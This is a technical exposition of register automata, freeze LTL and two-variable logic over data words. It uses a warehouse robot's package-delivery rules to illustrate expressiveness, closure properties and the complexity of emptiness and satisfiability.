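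An exchange argument shows that no nondeterministic automaton with k registers, which can store only identifiers it has read, accepts exactly the violations of Rule C. Suppose one did. It would have to accept the run in which the robot finds k+1 packages and then delivers a package q that it never found. Just before the delivery, at least one found package p is in no register, and q is in no register either because the automaton has not read it yet. Every test on the last event therefore gives the same result for p as for q, so the automaton also accepts the run that ends with "deliver p", even though that run meets Rule C.

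Guessing solves this problem by letting a register store an identifier that the automaton has not read yet. Michael Kaminski and Daniel Zeitlin added this ability in 2010 because, according to *Residuality and Learning for Nondeterministic Nominal Automata* (2019), automata without guessing are not closed under reversal. With guessing, an automaton can recognize violations of Rule C with one register. Before the first event, it stores an arbitrary identifier in the register. The run accepts if that package is delivered before it is found, and rejects if it is found first. The argument above no longer applies, because a register may already hold q before the delivery.

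*On the Containment Problem for Unambiguous Single-Register Automata with Guessing* (Mottet and Quaas, 2019) gives a similar example, an automaton that accepts sequences whose last identifier differs from all the earlier ones. On the sequence 1, 2, 2, 3, it has infinitely many runs, one for each possible guess other than 1, and only the run that guesses 3 accepts. A universal automaton for Rule C likewise has one run for each of the infinitely many identifiers, and each run rejects if the robot delivers the package with that run's identifier before finding it.

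Piórkowski calls a guess weak if the guessed identifier appears in the data word while a register still holds it, and strong otherwise. An accepting run for a violation of Rule C makes a weak guess, because the package's identifier appears when the robot delivers it. If identifiers can only be tested for equality, every automaton with strong guesses has an equivalent automaton without them.

Guessing does not help a nondeterministic automaton with Rule A. The proof for that rule chose a q that was not in any register, so it holds however identifiers got into the registers. Guessing also makes it undecidable whether a nondeterministic automaton with one register accepts every data word, which is decidable without guessing. This will matter for checking a controller against Rule C.

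If the record is complete, another option is a two-way automaton, which can move back and forth over it. *Regularity as seen by Alice and Bob* (Bojańczyk, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) recalls that a deterministic two-way automaton can detect whether any identifier appears twice. A similar automaton with one register can check Rule A when no package occurs in two finds. It stores the identifier of a find, scans right for the delivery, returns to the find with that identifier and moves on to the next one. The running time can grow with the square of the record's length, and whether a two-way automaton accepts any record is undecidable.

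### Combining rules

Someone with one automaton per rule will want a single automaton for all of them, and perhaps one for "this rule or that one". Demri and Lazić worked out which kinds allow this. The table covers one-way automata without guessing, where the two given automata have m and n registers:

| Kind | Both rules | At least one rule | The negation of a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | m + n registers | m + n registers | Same registers |
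| Nondeterministic | m + n registers | The larger of m and n | Not always possible |
| Universal | The larger of m and n | m + n registers | Not always possible |
| Alternating | The larger of m and n | The larger of m and n | Same registers |

A universal automaton for both rules branches at the start, with some runs checking one rule and the rest checking the other. No run checks both, so the rules can share registers. This makes universal automata suitable for a list of requirements that must all hold. Rules A, B and D together still need only one register, and adding Rules C and E raises the total to two, if guessing is allowed for Rule C. A nondeterministic automaton for both rules has to check them in the same run, so it needs both sets of registers at once.

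The entries "not always possible" follow from Rule A. Its violations have a nondeterministic automaton, while the rule itself has only a universal one.

Some useful requirements need alternation. Suppose the warehouse guarantees that the robot never finds a package twice, and the designer asks for Rule A only as long as this guarantee holds. The requirement is then "either the robot finds some package twice, or Rule A holds". A nondeterministic automaton can express the first part and a universal one the second, but neither kind can express the whole requirement, which follows from the same exchanges of packages as before. An alternating automaton can express it with one register by starting with an "or" between the two parts.

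*Nondet. and co-Nondet. Implies Det., for Data Languages* proves that if nondeterministic automata without guessing can recognise both the sequences that satisfy a rule and those that violate it, then deterministic automata can too. The result fails when guessing is allowed. A nondeterministic automaton can recognise the sequences whose last identifier appeared earlier, and one with guessing can recognise the complement, where the last identifier is new, but no deterministic automaton can recognise either.

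### Looking for the regular languages

Over a finite alphabet, the standard kinds of automata and regular expressions can usually express the same rules, which are called the regular languages. There is no agreed counterpart to the regular languages for data words. Bojańczyk and colleagues list seventeen models from the literature, including most of those above, and no two are equivalent over data words, though all seventeen recognise exactly the regular languages when the alphabet is finite.

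In a July 2026 paper, Bojańczyk and colleagues look for the right notion in a different way. They cut a word in two and give the first part to Alice and the second to Bob, who have unlimited computing power but can exchange only a fixed number of messages. Alice and Bob must correctly decide whether the word is in the language, wherever it is cut. Over a finite alphabet, where each message is a bit, they can do this for exactly the regular languages, a result from 1989. For an infinite alphabet, the paper also allows messages to contain identifiers, which the players can compare only for equality.

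This test gives a class somewhere between deterministic and nondeterministic register automata. Alice and Bob can decide whether the last identifier appeared earlier by having Bob send it to Alice, while a deterministic automaton cannot decide this. A nondeterministic automaton can decide whether some identifier appears twice, but Alice and Bob cannot.

Bojańczyk and colleagues conjecture that Alice and Bob can decide exactly the languages of unambiguous register automata, which are nondeterministic automata with at most one accepting run on each data word. For the conjecture to hold, the automata must allow guessing. Alice and Bob can always reverse their verdict, so the languages they can decide are closed under complement, but Mottet and Quaas note that the languages of unambiguous automata without guessing are not.

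They prove one half, that Alice and Bob can simulate any unambiguous automaton. In the proof, the two search for the state and register contents that the accepting run would have at the cut. There may be too many candidates to send, but at most one can be right, so either Alice or Bob can always name a few identifiers, at least one of which is in the right candidate. Each such message reduces the number of unknown registers, and after a fixed number of messages only a bounded list of candidates remains.

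They have partial evidence for the other half. Every language that Alice and Bob can decide has a register automaton that accepts a word when the number of accepting runs on that word is odd. Unambiguous automata are a special case, since they have at most one accepting run on each word. But automata that accept this way can also recognise the data words with an even number of distinct identifiers, which no nondeterministic automaton can do, so the evidence does not settle the matter.

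The conjecture would imply that unambiguous automata with guessing are closed under complement. Thomas Colcombet conjectured this closure in 2012 and presented it as a theorem in a 2015 paper, but Bojańczyk and colleagues consider it open. Both conjectures still appear to be open as of early December 2026.

Rule A is outside this class whether or not the conjecture is true. Let k be the number of messages, and give Alice k+1 finds and Bob the matching deliveries. Some package p appears in no message. If we replace p with a fresh identifier in Bob's part, the robot leaves p behind, but the messages and the verdict stay the same. Alice and Bob therefore cannot decide Rule A or its negation, and by the half of the conjecture already proved, no unambiguous automaton can express either. The automaton for violations is ambiguous because it has two accepting runs when the robot leaves two packages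 behind. If unambiguous automata are the right notion of regularity, the delivery goal is not regular.

Piórkowski's February 2026 paper recovers two of the classical equivalences for nondeterministic automata with guessing. One is with a form of regular expression that joins two data words by overlapping the last k letters of the first with the first k of the second, in reverse order, and then deleting the overlap. The overlap can carry k identifiers from one part to the next, as k registers would.

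The other equivalence is with a logic called Scoped MSO. Ordinary monadic second-order logic (MSO) can quantify over positions in a word and over sets of positions, and over finite alphabets it expresses exactly the regular languages. If formulas can also compare identifiers freely, satisfiability becomes undecidable. Scoped MSO therefore allows each comparison to involve at most one nested variable, meaning a position variable whose quantifier stands inside a negation. It also adds an operator that cuts the word into segments and requires a formula to hold in each, which recovers some of the lost expressive power.

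With x ~ y for "positions x and y have the same identifier", the violations of Rule A are

∃x (find(x) ∧ ¬∃y (x < y ∧ deliver(y) ∧ x ~ y))

Only y is nested here, so the formula is allowed. Rule A is this formula with a negation in front. The negation makes x nested as well, so the comparison x ~ y breaks the restriction. Rewriting the formula cannot help, because Scoped MSO expresses exactly what nondeterministic automata with guessing can, and no such automaton expresses Rule A.

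## Writing the rules in freeze LTL and two-variable logic

Scoped MSO can express the violations of Rule A but not the rule itself, whereas freeze LTL and two-variable logic can both express the rule. Freeze LTL adds registers to temporal logic, and two-variable logic describes a run by comparing two events at a time. The choice between them depends on the other rules in the specification, because some of Rules B to F fit only one of these two logics.

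### Storing and testing an identifier

Freeze LTL has the operators of LTL, with the labels of events as its basic propositions. For each register r it adds two constructs:

- ↓ᵣ φ stores the identifier of the current event in register r and then evaluates φ at the same event.
- ↑ᵣ holds if the identifier of the current event equals the one in register r. If the register is empty, ↑ᵣ is false.

Demri and Lazić also include the past operators X⁻¹ ("at the previous event"), F⁻¹ ("now or earlier") and U⁻¹ (the past version of "until"). The temporal operators move between events without changing the registers, while ↓ changes a register without moving to another event. In a complete formula, every ↑ᵣ is in the scope of a ↓ᵣ for the same register. The index can be omitted when there is only one register.

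A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the run's first event, starting with all registers empty. The run therefore needs at least one event, so a robot should log a "start" event even if it idles all day.

In this notation Rule A is

G(find → ↓F(deliver ∧ ↑))

At every find, the formula stores the package's identifier and requires a later delivery with the same one. Figueira (2012), in *Alternating register automata on finite data words and trees*, and Kara, Schwentick and Zeume (2010), in *Temporal Logics on Words with Multiple Data Values*, both illustrate the logic with this formula, using other labels. On a run of four events it works out as follows:

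| Position | Event | Identifier that ↓ stores | Where deliver ∧ ↑ holds | Value of find → ↓F(deliver ∧ ↑) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | find p1 | p1 | position 4 | true |
| 2 | find p2 | p2 | position 3 | true |
| 3 | deliver p2 | none needed | | true, because the event is not a find |
| 4 | deliver p1 | none needed | | true, because the event is not a find |

The last column is true at every position, as the operator G requires, so the run satisfies the formula. If the run stopped after the third event, nothing would match p1, so the first row and therefore the whole formula would be false.

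Each position has its own evaluation with its own copy of the register, so storing p2 at position 2 does not erase the p1 stored at position 1. This is why one register is enough for any number of packages. The universal automaton for Rule A works the same way, starting a new run at each find.

The position of ↓ matters. Because ↓ comes before G in ↓G(find → F(deliver ∧ ↑)), the formula stores only the first event's identifier. It holds on "find p1, find p2, deliver p1" because a delivery of p1 follows both finds, even though the robot never delivers p2.

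Exceptions are easy to add. If the robot may give up on a package it cannot reach, as long as it logs the event "abandon", the rule becomes G(find → ↓F((deliver ∨ abandon) ∧ ↑)). Demri, Lazić and Nowak give a rule of the same shape for computer memory in *On the freeze quantifier in Constraint LTL*: after a program allocates a memory location, it must either free it later or keep using it forever.

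### Where the freeze operator comes from

The operator first stored times, not names. Alur and Henzinger, in *A Really Temporal Logic*, a 1994 paper with a preliminary version from 1989, wanted to express deadlines such as "a response follows every request within 10 time units". With G and F for their box and diamond, their formula is

G x.(request → F y.(response ∧ y ≤ x + 10))

Here "x." freezes the variable x to the current time. An ordinary quantifier can do the same, as either ∀x(x = now → φ) or ∃x(x = now ∧ φ), which are equivalent because "now" has exactly one value. Freezing therefore amounts to quantifying over a single value, and Alur and Henzinger argue that this restriction keeps specifications readable. The same operator is much harder to handle computationally with package identifiers, because they can recur in any order, whereas Alur and Henzinger's times never decrease along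 a run.

Hybrid logic, the field of Valentin Goranko's work on reference pointers (1996), has an operator similar to freeze that stores the current position itself. Tim French (2003) studied a temporal logic of repeating states, in which a formula can test whether the current state is one stored earlier. According to Demri and colleagues, one version of French's logic matches freeze LTL with the same number of registers, except that it lacks "until" and has past operators.

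Lisitsa and Potapov, in *Temporal logic with predicate abstraction*, start from an idea of Melvin Fitting's. If c is a name whose value changes over time, the formula F(λx.P(x))(c) holds if, now or later, c's value at that moment has property P. The formula (λx.F P(x))(c) holds if c's current value has property P now or later, so it in effect freezes that value. Demri and colleagues found predicate abstraction and the freeze quantifier essentially the same, although the papers on each had apparently never cited those on the other.

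### Rules B to F in freeze LTL

**Rule B** forbids a second find or a second delivery of the same package:

¬F(find ∧ ↓XF(find ∧ ↑)) ∧ ¬F(deliver ∧ ↓XF(deliver ∧ ↑))

The formula needs one register and no past operators. The X is necessary because F includes the current event, so without X every find would count as its own duplicate.

Demri and colleagues express "no value ever repeats", a requirement for one-time codes in cryptographic protocols, with a more direct formula, written here as G↓XG¬↑. It is correct on the infinite runs they consider. On a finite run, the last event has no successor, so any formula that begins with X is false there, and no finite run satisfies G↓XG¬↑. Putting the negation in front of X, as in the formula for Rule B, avoids the problem.

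To allow for returned packages, a weaker rule lets the robot find a package again once it has delivered it:

G(find → ↓¬X(¬(deliver ∧ ↑) U (find ∧ ↑)))

After a find, the part inside the negation is true if the same package is found again with no delivery in between. Kara and colleagues give a similar rule for a server, under which a client may send a second query only after the server has answered the first.

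**Rule C** looks back from a delivery to an earlier find:

G(deliver → ↓F⁻¹(find ∧ ↑))

The formula for Rule C needs only one register, but it uses the past. No one-register formula that looks only forward can replace it. Figueira proves this for one-way alternating automata with one register and no guessing, which can express every such formula. These automata can check all but one of the conditions that make a sequence of events a correct run of a counter machine. The remaining condition is that every decrement has an earlier increment with the same identifier, which is Rule C with other labels. If the automata could check that too, their emptiness problem would be undecidable, but it is decidable. This argument does not settle the two-register case, because emptiness is undecidable there.

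If returned packages are allowed, Rule C is too weak, since one find would license any number of deliveries. A stricter version requires a find since the package's last delivery:

G(deliver → ↓X⁻¹(¬(deliver ∧ ↑) U⁻¹ (find ∧ ↑)))

**Rule D** forbids a "depot empty" report between a find and the delivery of that package:

G(find → ↓¬(¬(deliver ∧ ↑) U report))

It needs one register and no past operators. The part after ↓¬ describes a report that comes before any delivery of the stored package. If Rule B also holds, F can replace "until". Adapting the conditions that Demri and Lazić use for counter machines, one can split the rule into two parts:

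- G(find → ↓(F report → F(deliver ∧ ↑))), so a find with a later report also has a later delivery.
- ¬F(find ∧ ↓F(report ∧ F(deliver ∧ ↑))), so no report comes between a find and a later delivery of the same package.

Without Rule B, the second part is too strict because it rejects "find p1, deliver p1, report, deliver p1", which breaks Rule B but not Rule D.

**Rule E** excludes two packages whose deliveries come in the opposite order to their finds. If Rules B and C hold, the following formula expresses it:

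¬F(find ∧ ↓₁XF(find ∧ ↓₂F(deliver ∧ ↑₂ ∧ F(deliver ∧ ↑₁))))

The formula stores the first package in register 1 and the second in register 2, then checks for a delivery of the second followed by a delivery of the first. It uses only future operators. A less obvious formula with one register and past operators may exist, so this one does not prove that Rule E needs two registers.

**Rule F** is the only one of the six for which one identifier per event is not enough. Demri and colleagues allow an event to carry several named values and a formula to choose which value to store. In a slightly simplified notation, with r₁ and r₂ for the registers, the rule is

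G(find → ↓[r₁ := package] ↓[r₂ := address] G((deliver ∧ package = r₁) → address = r₂))

This formula has two registers and no past operators, and again there is no claim that two are necessary. If the log cannot hold two identifiers per event, the robot can write each find and each delivery as two consecutive events, for example "find p1" and then "to a1". The rule becomes

G(find → ↓₁X↓₂G((deliver ∧ ↑₁) → X↑₂))

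Kara and colleagues, whose logic is for events with several identifiers, likewise encode such events in runs where each event has one identifier. If there are only a few loading docks, a single register is enough, with the rule G(find_k → ↓G((deliver ∧ ↑) → deliver_k)) for each dock k. Here find_k and deliver_k are the labels for dock k, and "deliver" covers delivery to any dock.

### Two-variable logic

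Like Scoped MSO, first-order logic over data words has variables for positions in the run and statements such as find(x), x < y (x comes before y) and x ~ y (x and y have the same identifier). The statement y = x + 1 means y comes immediately after x. Two-variable logic allows only two variables, x and y, but a formula may reuse them. Bojańczyk, David and colleagues chose this restriction in *Two-Variable Logic on Data Words* because satisfiability is decidable with two variables and undecidable with three.

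Rules A, B and C fit easily:

- Rule A: ∀x(find(x) → ∃y(x < y ∧ deliver(y) ∧ x ~ y))
- Rule B: ∀x∀y(find(x) ∧ find(y) ∧ x ~ y → x = y), and the same with "deliver" in place of "find"
- Rule C: ∀x(deliver(x) → ∃y(y < x ∧ find(y) ∧ x ~ y))

Rules A and C differ only in their labels and in the direction of <, because formulas in this logic can refer to the past as easily as to the future.

Together the three rules force the number of finds to equal the number of deliveries. Rules A and B give each find its own delivery, and Rules B and C give each delivery its own find. Bojańczyk and colleagues use similar formulas, without the order, to describe the words with as many a's as b's. No finite automaton that reads only the labels can check this equality, so identifiers are useful even for specifying properties of the labels alone.

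Reusing a variable lets a formula describe a longer chain of events. For example, this formula requires every find to have a later delivery of the same package, with a report at some point after that delivery:

∀x(find(x) → ∃y(x < y ∧ deliver(y) ∧ x ~ y ∧ ∃x(y < x ∧ report(x))))

The second ∃x reuses x for the report, so the formula can no longer refer to the find. Two-variable logic cannot express Rule D, which concerns a find, a report and a delivery at once, because otherwise satisfiability for this logic would be undecidable.

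Two-variable logic also cannot express Rule E. Bojańczyk and colleagues translate every two-variable formula into a data automaton, which works in two stages. First, a nondeterministic finite automaton reads only the labels and gives each event a mark from a finite list. Then a second finite automaton checks each package separately, reading the marks on that package's events in order.

Suppose some data automaton accepted exactly the runs that meet Rule E. Consider a run in which the robot finds n packages and delivers them in the same order, where n is larger than the number of marks. Two of the finds must carry the same mark. Swapping the identifiers of these two finds changes no label, and each package keeps the same sequence of marks. The automaton therefore also accepts the altered run, which delivers the two packages in the wrong order. The swap does not affect whether the run meets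 Rules A, B and C, so assuming those rules does not help.

Rule F has a short formula if the logic has two equality relations, one for packages and one for addresses:

∀x∀y(find(x) ∧ deliver(y) ∧ x < y ∧ x ~package y → x ~address y)

The second relation, however, makes satisfiability undecidable.

### Two-variable logic as a form of freeze LTL

A variable for a position and a register for an identifier look like different devices. Demri and Lazić prove that two-variable logic has exactly the same expressive power as a restricted form of freeze LTL with one register, which they call simple. In a simple formula, a ↓ stands immediately before every temporal operator and nowhere else. The operators are

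- X and X⁻¹, which move one event forward or back
- XXF and X⁻¹X⁻¹F⁻¹, which move to some event at least two steps ahead or back

Each of the last two counts as a single operator. If the first-order formulas use < but not "+ 1", only XF and X⁻¹F⁻¹ are needed. Neither case uses "until".

A simple formula stores an identifier before every move, so its register always holds the identifier of the event it has just left. It can compare the current event only with that one, and a formula with two variables has the same limit.

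Rule A takes a little rewriting to become simple. Let α stand for find → ↓XF(deliver ∧ ↑). The rule is then

α ∧ ¬↓XF¬α

The first α covers the first event, and the rest of the formula covers all later events. When α applies at a later event, its own ↓ overwrites the identifier that the outer ↓ stored. This is safe because α never uses the old identifier.

The translation from a simple formula to a two-variable formula starts at x and swaps the two variables at every move. The test ↑ becomes x ~ y, and ↓XFψ becomes ∃y(x < y ∧ ψ′), where ψ′ is the translation of ψ at y. The formula α thus becomes find(x) → ∃y(x < y ∧ deliver(y) ∧ x ~ y), which is the core of the formula for Rule A. Each symbol becomes a piece of bounded size, so the formula grows by at most a constant factor.

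The opposite translation is harder. A two-variable formula ∃yβ can mix statements about x, about y, and about both, but after moving to y a simple formula remembers only the identifier at x. It must therefore settle everything else about x before it moves. The translation lists every possible case:

1. Where y lies relative to x: at least two steps before, one step before, at the same position, one step after, or at least two steps after.
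2. Whether x and y have the same identifier.
3. Which of the N statements about x alone are true.

This gives 5 × 2 × 2ᴺ cases, or 10,240 for N = 10. In each case, the formula checks the statements about x, moves to y, checks whether the identifiers match as assumed, and evaluates what remains of β. The process repeats for each nested quantifier, but Demri and Lazić show that the translated formula's length is at most exponential in the original's. Their proof adapts a 2002 result by Kousha Etessami, Moshe Vardi and Thomas Wilke for words without identifiers, where exponential growth is unavoidable for some formulas.

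The comparison changes if freeze LTL loses its past operators but keeps "until" and may hold an identifier over several moves. This is the one-register logic whose satisfiability is decidable on finite runs. Neither this logic nor two-variable logic contains the other, as Demri and colleagues also observe. Of the two, only two-variable logic can express Rule C and only the forward-looking freeze logic can express Rule D, so a warehouse with both rules needs a larger logic.

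### From a formula to an automaton

Demri and Lazić translate every freeze formula into an alternating register automaton with the same number of registers. The first step is to push negations inward until they stand only before labels and tests. The automaton then gets one state for each subformula, plus a few auxiliary states, and the form of the subformula determines the transition:

| Subformula | What the automaton does in its state |
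|---|---|
| a label | accepts if the current event has this label, otherwise rejects |
| ↑ | accepts if the current identifier equals the one in the register, otherwise rejects |
| ↓φ | stores the current identifier and goes to φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | branches into φ and ψ with "and" |
| φ ∨ ψ | branches into φ and ψ with "or" |
| Xφ | moves to the next event and goes to φ, or rejects if there is no next event |
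| φ U ψ | branches with "or" into ψ and φ ∧ X(φ U ψ) |

For Rule A, the first step gives G(¬find ∨ ↓F(deliver ∧ ↑)). Its automaton has three main states:

1. The state for G branches with "and". One branch checks the inner formula at the current event, and the other stays in the state for G and moves to the next event. If there is no next event, the second branch accepts.
2. The state for the inner formula branches with "or". One branch accepts if the event is not a find, and the other stores the identifier and goes to the state for F.
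3. The state for F also branches with "or". One branch checks that the current event is a delivery of the stored package, and the other moves to the next event and stays in the state for F. If there is no next event, the second branch rejects.

These are the states "watch" and "wait" of the universal automaton for Rule A, with an extra state in between. The only significant difference is that the player "automaton" may ignore a matching delivery and keep waiting. Ignoring a match never helps that player, so a test can replace the choice, which makes the automaton universal.

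Figueira describes a run of such an automaton as a set of threads, each with a state and a stored identifier, which all move to the next event together. The automaton accepts when no thread is left. After "find p1, find p2, deliver p2", one thread is still waiting for p1 to be delivered. If the run ends there, that thread has no next event to move to, and the automaton rejects.

On infinite runs, a branch again accepts if the largest number it visits infinitely often is even. Demri and Lazić give "until" states odd numbers and their duals even ones. F is a special case of "until" and G is a dual, so a branch that waits forever for a delivery does not accept, while one that watches forever for new finds does.

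A formula that looks only forward translates into a one-way automaton. Past operators make the automaton two-way, because it has to return to earlier events. Some automata have no equivalent formula. For example, a finite automaton can check that a run has an even number of events, but no freeze formula can. When all events in a run have the same label and identifier, every test of a stored identifier succeeds, so freeze LTL reduces to ordinary LTL, which cannot distinguish even lengths from odd ones.

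### Rules, formulas and fragments

The last column gives the most restricted of these logics known to express each rule. The formula for Rule E assumes Rules B and C.

| Rule | Freeze LTL formula | Registers | Past operators | Identifiers per event | Smallest known fragment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | G(find → ↓F(deliver ∧ ↑)) | 1 | no | 1 | One register with F; also two-variable logic |
| B | ¬F(find ∧ ↓XF(find ∧ ↑)) ∧ ¬F(deliver ∧ ↓XF(deliver ∧ ↑)) | 1 | no | 1 | One register with X and F; also two-variable logic |
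| C | G(deliver → ↓F⁻¹(find ∧ ↑)) | 1 | yes | 1 | Two-variable logic, or equivalently simple freeze LTL |
| D | G(find → ↓¬(¬(deliver ∧ ↑) U report)) | 1 | no | 1 | One register with U; F is enough if Rule B holds |
| E | ¬F(find ∧ ↓₁XF(find ∧ ↓₂F(deliver ∧ ↑₂ ∧ F(deliver ∧ ↑₁)))) | 2 | no | 1 | Two registers with X and F |
| F | G(find → ↓[r₁ := package] ↓[r₂ := address] G((deliver ∧ package = r₁) → address = r₂)) | 2 | no | 2 | Two registers with F; also two-variable logic with two equality relations |

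## Testing whether a set of rules can be satisfied

Rule A is easy to satisfy on its own, since a robot can do it by finding p1 and then delivering it. But a warehouse usually has other rules, and several reasonable rules can together exclude every run. If they do, no controller can succeed, so it makes sense to test the set of rules before building or training a controller.

Suppose that, to save trips, each shift must consist of one or more rounds of "find, find, deliver". This requirement and Rule A can be satisfied together, for example by "find p1, find p1, deliver p1". Adding Rule B, which forbids finding a package twice, makes the set contradictory. In n rounds the robot finds 2n different packages, and Rule A requires a delivery for each, but there are only n deliveries. A formula without identifiers would not reveal the contradiction, since "find, find, deliver" satisfies G(find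 → F deliver).

If the shift never ends, the contradiction disappears. A robot that always delivers the longest-waiting package eventually gets to every package, although its backlog grows by one each round. Whoever tests the rules therefore has to decide first whether runs end.

Running the same test with F find added to the rules shows whether they allow the robot to do any work or only to stay idle. A new rule is redundant if the old rules together with its negation are unsatisfiable.

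For an automaton, the corresponding problem is emptiness, or whether the automaton accepts any run. The three procedures below each cover a different class of rules. Unlike a search through ever longer runs, they can also show that a set of rules is contradictory.

### Keeping only which registers are equal

Nondeterministic register automata can express the violations of Rule A. They can also express the rule itself if the robot never has more than k packages pending.

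Such an automaton has infinitely many possible register contents, but its tests reveal only whether the current identifier equals a stored one. A search for an accepted run can therefore forget the identifiers. It keeps the automaton's state and the equality pattern, which records which registers are empty and which of the others hold the same identifier. With three registers there are 15 patterns:

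| Registers filled | Possible patterns | Number |
|---|---|---|
| none | all empty | 1 |
| one | register 1, 2 or 3 | 3 |
| two | three pairs, each equal or different | 6 |
| three | all equal, exactly two equal (three ways), or all different | 5 |

For example, the contents (p4, p7, p7) and (p9, p2, p2) have the same pattern. If the next identifier equals the one in register 1 and the automaton copies it into register 2, the contents become (p4, p4, p7) and (p9, p9, p2), which again share a pattern.

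Every path through the patterns corresponds to a real run. When a step requires an identifier that is in some register, the run reuses it. When a step requires one that is in no register, the run can always find one because there are infinitely many identifiers. This works because the automaton reads from left to right, whereas a two-way automaton could return to an earlier event and compare identifiers that the pattern no longer records.

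Testing emptiness now means searching a finite graph whose nodes each combine a state with a pattern. Demri and Lazić also record in each node the current label, whether the current event is the last, and which registers hold that event's identifier. For finite runs, the search is for a path from the start to an accepting node. For infinite runs, one can also search for a path that leads into a suitable loop.

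The graph grows quickly with the number of registers, from 15 patterns for three registers to 203 for five and 678,570 for ten. The search can avoid storing the graph by guessing a path one step at a time and remembering only the current node and the step count, which takes memory polynomial in the number of registers. If the number of registers is fixed, the search needs memory only logarithmic in the number of states, so the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

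Demri and Lazić show that emptiness is PSPACE-complete, even for deterministic automata. Their proof takes a Turing machine whose tape has m cells, each containing 0 or 1, and builds an automaton with m + 2 registers. Two registers hold different identifiers that stand for 0 and 1, and the other m hold the contents of the cells. The automaton accepts a data word that lists the tape's contents at each step of the machine's computation. Since m cells have 2ᵐ possible contents, the shortest accepted run can be exponentially long. For a machine that counts up in binary on 20 cells, the run includes more than a million versions of the tape.

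In the variant that Sakamoto and Ikeda studied in 2000, emptiness is only NP-complete. Their registers must all hold different identifiers, so a pattern records only which registers are filled. Three registers have eight such patterns, but a single run passes through at most four of them because a filled register never becomes empty again. If an automaton with k registers and n states accepts any run, the shortest one therefore has at most (k + 1)n steps. A program can guess a run of this length and check it in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. It is NP-hard because the choice of which registers to fill can encode a true or false value for each variable in a Boolean formula.

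### Counting pending packages

The universal automaton for Rule A can hold any number of identifiers at once, so no fixed list of patterns is enough. But two packages that are both waiting for delivery are interchangeable from then on, so it is enough to count the waiting packages.

Demri and Lazić apply this idea to every alternating automaton with one register, and hence to every forward-looking freeze formula with one register. After each event, they put two identifiers in the same group if the branches holding one are in the same set of states as the branches holding the other. They then build a counter automaton, which is a finite automaton that can also add one to a counter, subtract one, and test for zero. It reads only the labels and has one counter for each group. An automaton with q states can have 2^q − 1 groups, and the construction uses another 4^q counters for intermediate steps.

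Simple rules need far fewer. Under other labels, Demri and Lazić use Rule A together with the ban on finding a package twice as an example, and one counter suffices:

- On a find, the automaton adds 1.
- On a delivery, it guesses whether the package was pending. If so it subtracts 1, and otherwise it leaves the counter alone.
- At the end of the run, it accepts if the counter is 0.

On the six-event run from the beginning, the counter always equals the number of pending packages:

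| Event | Label read | Counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| find p1 | find | 1 |
| find p2 | find | 2 |
| deliver p2 | deliver | 1 |
| find p3 | find | 2 |
| deliver p1 | deliver | 1 |
| deliver p3 | deliver | 0 |

The counter automaton accepts a sequence of labels exactly when we can add identifiers to it that satisfy the two rules. We can therefore test whether the rules are satisfiable by testing whether the automaton accepts any sequence, which is the emptiness problem. This reduction does not by itself show that satisfiability is decidable, because emptiness is undecidable for counter automata with two counters and zero tests.

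### Why counting errors do no harm

Demri and Lazić get around this by using incrementing counter automata, in which any counter may erroneously increase at any time. For the automata their construction produces, these errors do not change which sequences of labels the automaton accepts.

On the labels "find, deliver, deliver", the counter might rise to 1 at the find and then jump to 2 by mistake. The two deliveries bring it down to 0, and the automaton accepts. It would also have accepted without the error, by subtracting 1 at the first delivery and treating the second as the delivery of a package that was not pending.

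An erroneous unit in a counter acts like an extra package that still has to be delivered. A run that delivers every package, including the extra one, has delivered all the real ones. Errors can't help a run pass a zero test either, because they only increase counters.

Allowing errors makes the search much easier. The automaton can do anything from low counter values that it can do from higher ones, because an error can raise them first. The search can therefore abandon a path when it returns to a state with every counter at least as high as it was in that state earlier on the same path.

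For the contradictory site rules, this search is short. It has to find a point after a delivery where the counter is 0.

| Point in the shift | Possible counter values | What the search does |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | continues |
| After the first find of round 1 | 1 | continues |
| After the second find of round 1 | 2 | continues |
| After the delivery of round 1 | 1 or 2 | continues, since neither is 0 |
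| After the first find of round 2 | 2 or 3 | stops, since the value at this point of round 1 was only 1 |

If the robot could complete the shift from a value of 2 or 3 at the last point, it could also do so from the value of 1 one round earlier. Checking seven combinations is enough to show that no shift of any length satisfies the rules.

With several counters, two lists of values may be incomparable. For example, neither (3, 0) nor (1, 5) is at least as large as the other in both places. By Dickson's lemma, however, every infinite sequence of lists of k natural numbers contains a list that is at least as large in every place as some earlier one. Every path therefore still ends after finitely many steps, and since there are only finitely many ways to continue at each step, the whole search is finite.

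Demri and Lazić describe this kind of search for infinite runs. For finite runs, they reverse all the transitions, so that counters lose units by mistake instead of gaining them, and then use Richard Mayr's 2003 theorem on such lossy counter machines. Figueira simplifies the proof by leaving out the counter automaton and comparing the sets of threads directly. The simplified argument also covers automata that can guess an identifier and store it. The player who wants acceptance must make the guess, because the problem becomes undecidable if the opponent makes it, as Rule C would require.

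### What "not primitive recursive" means

Dickson's lemma gives no useful bound on how long the search takes. With two counters, the second can restart from a higher value each time the first falls by one. For example, a path can go from (2, 0) to (1, 100), (1, 99) and so on down to (1, 0), then jump to (0, 1000) and count down again. Every further counter adds another level of restarts.

A function is primitive recursive if a program can compute it using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts. Addition, multiplication, powers, and towers of powers are all primitive recursive. To measure growth beyond this, *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (Czerwiński and Orlikowski, 2021) defines a hierarchy of fast-growing functions. The first is F₁(n) = 2n, and each later Fₖ(n) is the result of applying Fₖ₋₁ n times, starting from 1. So F₂(n)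 is 2ⁿ, and F₃(n) is a tower of n twos.

| n | F₁(n) | F₂(n) | F₃(n) | F₄(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 65,536 | a tower of 65,536 twos |

Every function in the hierarchy is primitive recursive, and every primitive recursive function eventually stays below one of them. The Ackermann function Fₙ(n) moves to a higher level as n grows, so it eventually exceeds every primitive recursive function.

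Demri and Lazić prove that satisfiability for forward-looking freeze LTL with one register is decidable over finite runs but not primitive recursive, so no fixed Fₖ bounds the running time of a program that decides it. The shortest satisfying run can also be longer than any fixed Fₖ of the formula's length. If some Fₖ always bounded its length, a program could try all data words up to that bound, and the problem would be primitive recursive.

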